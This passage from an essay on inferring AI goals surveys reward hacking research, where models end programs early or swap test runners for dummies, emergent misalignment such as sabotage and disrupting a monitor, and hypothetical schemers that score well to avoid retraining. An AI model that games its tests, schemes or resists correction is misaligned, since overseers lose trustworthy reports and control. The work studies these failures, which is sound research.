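| Agent's route | random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route | random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. As the probes' predictions improved from copy to copy, so did the network's ability to solve extra levels when given five steps of computation before moving. We would expect this if the probes were reading a plan that the network was still refining.

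These edits separate one part of the agent's competence from its objective more clearly than the maze edits do, because they changed the agent's route and it still got every box onto a target.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plans of a network of the same type directly from individual channels. They labelled 59 of its 96 main channels as carrying paths for the agent or the boxes. Erasing the information these channels stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The researchers couldn't find a clear meaning for 21 channels.

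The network plans by starting short paths at the boxes and targets, extending them square by square, and cutting back those that run into obstacles. None of the labelled groups of channels is a reward for getting boxes onto targets. The closest thing to a preference is that the weights start paths at the targets and extend them backwards. This fits the suggestion that a preference can be an observer's summary of many parameters rather than a separate part of the program.

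Taufeeque and colleagues also improved the network's planning by hand. It had trained only on 10×10 boards, and its longer paths tended to fade. Multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 let it solve a 40×40 level. The ambiguity matters when someone improves an agent's planning without knowing its objective, and this was a small test of that case. If the agent had been trying and failing to keep boxes off the targets, better planning should have helped it keep them off. Instead, it put the boxes on the targets, though one level is not much evidence.

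### Mistakes on the agent's own map

Activations may also show whether a failure comes from a false belief. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, navigate to a goal square on grids with walls. They trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations, including the positions of the model and the goal. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map, which suggests that many of its errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

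However, the reconstructed map may not be the model's real belief. Across grid sizes, about 87% of the model's moves were right on the true grid, but only 82.5% were right on the reconstructed one. If the model was acting on its own map, the probes must have added errors. Arghal and colleagues suggest this happened because they reduced a blurred estimate of each position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate squares, more of the moves were right on the reconstructed maps than on the true grid, but more candidates also make a match easier.

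Even a correct reconstruction wouldn't show that the model uses the information. In preliminary tests, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, didn't affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in all the layers at once, and at other positions in the text.

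This method also relies on knowing the goal, which the researchers stated in the prompt. When they placed a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The model may have wanted the key or wrongly believed that it would need one.

### What an edit can test

Editing the maze agent's activations gives a developer new evidence, but Theorem 1 still applies, because a list of the agent's actions for every possible combination of image and edit would just be a larger policy. We could predict the result of every edit by assuming either that the agent likes cheese and goes wherever the edit makes it see some, or that it hates cheese and always moves towards what it is trying to avoid.

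Edits can test a claim about what a particular part of the agent does. If 11 channels track the cheese, replacing their contents with those from another maze should change the agent's behavior only when the cheese is in a different place in that maze. The maze experiment mostly confirmed this, but behavior also changed in 11% of mazes when the cheese was in the same place, so tracking the cheese wasn't quite all the channels did. If the channels had tracked the walls instead, the experiment would probably have exposed the mistake.

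But someone has to propose the claim first. Bush and colleagues chose their two concepts before training any probes, Mini and colleagues picked their channels by eye, and Taufeeque and colleagues labelled theirs by hand. In *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, Armstrong suggests language models as another source of assumptions about people, but maintains that goals can't be deduced without any assumptions.

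He makes a similarly limited claim for looking inside the agent. In a discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants non-human Alice*, he says this approach gets around the theorem because two algorithms with the same policy can have different preferences. It still requires the normative assumption that an agent's actual preferences are the judgements of better and worse in its internal models, after some reconciliation.

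A reader replied that we would also need to know which models and judgements are the agent's own. Someone who imagines what a friend wants has a model in their head of preferences that aren't their own. A chess program that predicts its opponent's replies might similarly contain two objectives, one for each side. Editing either could change the program's moves, so a developer would have to trace how the program used each objective to find out which one was its own.

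## What language-model training shows

Developers first train a language model to predict text, so it learns to imitate writers with many different goals before it receives any reward. They then often use reinforcement learning, for example by giving the model a reward of 1 when its code passes a set of tests. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 help show how far such rewards determine what the model learns to pursue.

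Many of these experiments involve *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend. A coding model may end the program with a success signal before the tests run, or define an object that counts as equal to everything, so any comparison with the right answer succeeds. The reward is corrupt, like the boat's score in the lagoon, but the model still receives it.

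### The same hacks, different conduct elsewhere

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about reward hacks through synthetic documents, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its own products. According to the summary in Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), the model that learned to hack also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and committed sabotage in tests unrelated to hacking. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases like this, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general.

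Three remedies worked: preventing the hacks, adding varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting*, which changes the instructions during training so that they allow or request the hacks. Inoculation prompting leaves the hacks and their rewards in place, but the model still behaved better elsewhere.

A hack earned the same reward with or without the new instructions, so a developer who looked only at which outputs earned reward could not have predicted how the model would treat a malicious user. But the instructions are part of the model's input, so the two versions of the training differed in what they rewarded the model for doing. Rewarding hacks that the instructions allowed may strengthen a tendency to follow instructions, while rewarding hacks that they did not allow may strengthen a tendency to cheat.

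Anthropic's "persona selection model" offers one explanation of why it matters whether hacks are permitted. It treats a language model as simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine the model's behavior. On this view, rewarding forbidden hacks could make the character more prone to cheating in general, whereas an obedient character could carry out permitted hacks without changing.

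Few people outside Anthropic can repeat the study, because its models and training environments are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models and programming problems that allowed three hacks (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). In one version, the prompt included a description of the hacks and a request not to use them. In another, the prompt didn't mention the hacks, and the model learned about them from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents.

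All four models learned to hack in the first version, and the two Olmo models did in the second. The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. This table shows two runs of each Olmo model in the second version. The overall score averages several tests, including the two in the last columns.

| Model and run | Overall misalignment | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
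| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The two runs of each model used the same reward function but different random seeds, yet one Olmo 7B run framed the colleague far more often than the other. Hacking may not explain all of this misbehaviour, because Olmo 7B also became slightly more misaligned when Golechha and colleagues disabled the hacks.

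Golechha and colleagues also varied the *KL penalty*, which discourages a model from moving away from its original probabilities. With a higher penalty, Olmo 32B still learned to hack, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. It also showed less misalignment elsewhere. They suggest that a model that hacks without reasoning about it may have memorised the trick, and so learned less about cheating in general.

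Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misbehaviour. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in a more varied set of coding environments, and both models discovered hacks without documents or hints about them. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also hacked more often in unfamiliar environments. But their scores on the six misalignment tests from the Anthropic study stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training.

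Both models developed emergent misalignment when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them directly on examples of bad behaviour, so they are capable of it. The researchers' best guess is that reinforcement learning taught the models a collection of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. Models with a general drive for reward should have searched hard for exploits everywhere, but these often tried one idea in a new environment and then stopped. Yudelson and Ivanov accept that their training may have been too short or poorly tuned, and that nearly all of it involved software.

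They also tried the opposite of inoculation by adding a prompt, partway through training, that called hacking unsafe and unacceptable. The reward fell briefly while the model obeyed, then recovered as it went back to hacking. After about 50 further training steps, the misalignment scores had hardly changed, and the model never mentioned the prompt in its reasoning. So changing the framing doesn't always change what a model learns, perhaps because this model had come to ignore that part of its input. A reader's comment on the essay quotes a similar finding from OpenAI, whose researchers saw no sign of a generally malicious persona when their model misbehaved.

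### Inoculation in supervised training

The first papers on inoculation prompting, both from October 2025, use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses and receives no reward. They are therefore indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, but they show more clearly how the same outputs can teach a model different things.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions that were all answered in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When they added a sentence about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish without capitals. The target responses were the same in all three cases.

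Spanish and capital letters always occurred together here, just as the coin was always at the right-hand end of the corridor. A sentence in the prompt determined which of the two habits the model showed after that sentence was removed.

Tan and colleagues' explanation is that supervised training changes a model more when the model gave the correct output a low probability. Suppose the model assigns Spanish a probability of 0.01 under an ordinary prompt and 0.99 when the prompt includes the added sentence. The usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability, is then about 4.6 without the sentence and 0.01 with it. Training with the added sentence therefore puts little pressure on the model to use Spanish generally.

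The same technique reduced emergent misalignment. Models that learned to write insecure code usually became malicious in other conversations too. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts prevented most of this, and the models still learned to write insecure code. But some prompts could still bring the misbehaviour back, so the models may have learned to behave badly only in certain contexts.

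Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested inoculation on four other unwanted behaviours: hacking code tests, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with users' wrong answers, and writing abusive replies. Inoculation reduced all four, with little loss of the skills the examples were meant to teach. Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually worked better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

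One model, Qwen 2, didn't fit this pattern. None of the prompts made the untrained model hack, but several still protected it. If inoculation works only by making the bad behaviour less surprising from the start, these prompts should have had no effect. Wording also mattered. Telling a model to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. Inoculation made two of the six models tested more likely to misbehave when asked to.

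Later work uses reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) compares inoculation to penalizing detected hacks in a small model that could overwrite its own tests or earn reward by flattering patients.

### Correct answers and suspect reasoning

Correct labels don't guarantee that a model learns the intended behavior either. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so the model could pass every test only by writing a special case for that one. When the prompt encouraged this hack, the model used it 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten responses to each problem, kept only honest solutions, and checked them with a second model and by hand. They then removed the encouragement to hack from the prompts and trained GPT-4o-mini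 on the resulting 146 examples.

The trained model hacked *more* on new problems of the same kind. When the encouragement was kept in the training prompts, the model hacked less, as one would expect from training on honest solutions.

The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each solution, which training reinforced along with the code. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them, even though the code that followed was honest. In one example, the model considered adding a workaround for the incorrect tests, then decided to write the correct logic.

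The labels were thus correct about the final code but didn't cover the reasoning. Keeping honest solutions and discarding hacks is much like giving honest solutions a reward of 1 and hacks a reward of 0, so a reward based only on final answers could have the same gap. It is less certain that it does, because the experiment used supervised training and changed the prompt. Azarbal and colleagues say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

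The effect also depended on the model. The same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. But in every model, removing the encouragement led to more hacking than keeping it. Several readers suggested a further test, training on the code without the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that it would be valuable.

Turner sees the result as support for the view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. One reader replied that this combines two claims. The first is that training on a written line of reasoning makes the model more likely to write such reasoning again. The second is that training strengthens the internal computation that produced the reasoning. The second doesn't follow from the first, because a different computation might be the easiest way to make those words more likely. The experiment supports the first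 claim better than the second.

### Motives that earn the same reward

If reward hacking can lead to such different conduct, a developer would want to know the motive behind it. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris argue that a model with any of several motives would earn the highest possible reward. Their example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a second model that judges its work.

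Suppose that one of ten tests is wrong. A model that only wants to write correct code passes nine, while one that also satisfies the wrong test passes ten. Training therefore works against the motive the developers intended. But at least three other kinds of motive lead a capable model to pass all ten:

- A *fitness-seeker* wants the reward itself, or wants its present tendencies to keep their influence after training.
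- A *schemer* wants something later, such as long-term power, and scores well so that developers will deploy it with its goal intact.
- A *kludge* is a collection of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the judge, that together produce the best score.

By the argument from training scores, the reward can't favour one of these over another while they produce the same actions, though they could act very differently later. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that a competent reward-seeker would have reason to find new ways of getting reward as it became more powerful. A kludge tuned to its training would be unlikely to pursue such strategies competently.

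Mallen and Shlegeris describe a test that could separate some of these motives, in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants only reward accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then retrain it, while a model that wants to keep its influence refuses, to avoid being retrained. A schemer could refuse for the same reason, and so could a model with good intentions, so a refusal doesn't settle the most important question, which is whether the model is a schemer or has good intentions.

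Other influences on training may break the tie, but they don't all favour the same motive. A single general motive may be simpler to store than many narrow ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. Many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, which favours schemers. Narrow motives need less reasoning, which favours kludges. Training may also never reach the maximum score. Many models probably finish training without trying some of the available hacks, so the reward never reinforces those hacks and the models stay closer to what they learned from text.

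Mallen and Shlegeris also recognise that training could change a belief instead of a motive. When a well-meaning model loses reward for refusing to write a wrong answer into its code, training might make it want to write such answers, or make it believe that its developers want them. The two changes produce the same behaviour until someone convinces the model that the developers want honest code.

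Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses this idea to measure reward-seeking. A model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to do the intended task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore train models on synthetic documents that change the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that the two aims require different actions.

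This works if the documents change only what the model believes. Golechha and colleagues found that documents about reward hacking made two of their four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, so documents can change behavior in other ways. Comparing models that read opposite claims about the grader should cancel some of these side effects. The results are also harder to interpret if models suspect they are being tested. Mallen and Shlegeris warn that training a model against close substitutes for its evaluations may make it more aware of being evaluated, which they think happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

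### Reading a reward from probabilities

Another way to look for a model's objective is to calculate a reward from its probabilities. The formula comes from direct preference optimization, a training method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Let π_ref be the model before this training and π the model afterwards, and let y be a response to a prompt x. Suppose that π maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty of strength β. Then

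π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all responses to x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

This is the *implicit reward*. The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. If training raises the probability of a hack from 0.1 to 0.5 and lowers that of an honest solution from 0.9 to 0.5, then with β = 1 the hack's implicit reward is higher by log 5 − log(5/9), or about 2.2. With β = 0.1, the gap is about 0.22. We can't compare the rewards of responses to different prompts from the probabilities alone, because each prompt has its own unknown constant.

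The formula assumes a planner that maximises reward exactly, subject to a KL penalty with a known β and a known starting model. This resembles Boltzmann rationality, except that the planner weights responses by their probability under the starting model instead of equally. In direct preference optimization, the assumption is a convenient choice because it lets developers train a model on people's preferences without building a separate reward model. It becomes a claim about the model's mind only if someone interprets the implicit reward as the model's desires.

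We can't confirm that claim from the probabilities. If the old model gave every response a nonzero probability, there is an implicit reward that reproduces the new model exactly, just as the greedy pair reproduces any policy. A planner that *minimises* reward, with the same penalty for changing, would fit equally well if we reversed the sign of every reward.

The formula also counts new skills as new preferences. Suppose a model solves a maths problem correctly 10% of the time before training and 50% afterwards. The correct answer's implicit reward is now 2.2 above the wrong answer's, the same gap as for the hack. But training may have improved the model's skill without changing its preference for correct answers.

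On prompts that were not used in training, an implicit reward need not match any reward the model received. If a model trained only on code becomes more likely to frame a colleague, framing has a higher implicit reward than before, although nobody rewarded it. If a model lied 90% of the time both before and after training, lying has no higher implicit reward than telling the truth. The formula describes how training changed the model, so it may leave out much of what the model already tended to do.

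### Systematic and random error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use repeated attempts at the same task to ask whether models fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. They split the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers vary around that average. *Incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with consistently pursuing a wrong objective, and variance with failures that resemble industrial accidents.

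For coding tasks, each test scores 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose the code passes a test in 90% of attempts. The average squared distance from 1 is 0.1, of which 0.01 is bias² and 0.09 is variance, so the incoherence, the share due to variance, is 90%. For a single test, incoherence equals the pass rate. A model can therefore become more incoherent on this measure by getting better at a test it used to fail every time. Across many tests, incoherence follows the pass rate less closely.

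The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and far weaker than the best current models. Most estimates came from at least 30 attempts per question. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The difficulty of those questions does not fully explain this, because when Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent, although their average scores were similar.

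Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance as expected and left the bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world can rarely average its attempts this way, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small language models to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers suggest that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. But all the examples had the same kind of objective, so some of the remaining bias could come from inaccurate arithmetic.

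An agent can make systematic errors without having the wrong goal. The three-cell robot that always steps right makes the same mistake every time the coin is on its left, but it may be a coin-seeker that can't see in that direction. A language model that has learned a false fact will give the same wrong answer in every attempt, even if its goal is to answer correctly. Repeating the question shows that the error is stable, but a wrong goal, a false belief or a missing skill could each produce a stable error.

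Random outcomes don't rule out a wrong goal. A robot whose only goal is to get away from a coin might run left in one attempt and right in the next. Its final position varies widely even though it avoids the coin every time, so how coherent it looks depends on which outcome the researcher measures.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias further into the model's average deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what the developers intended. The second part is error in the reward itself, but the first still mixes the effects of the model's learned objective and its competence. They believe that their tasks involved little reward error, but worry that it would dominate if capable models were trained on badly specified objectives. Their coding measure would not detect this error, because a model that passed every test by hacking it, in every attempt, would have an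 error of zero.
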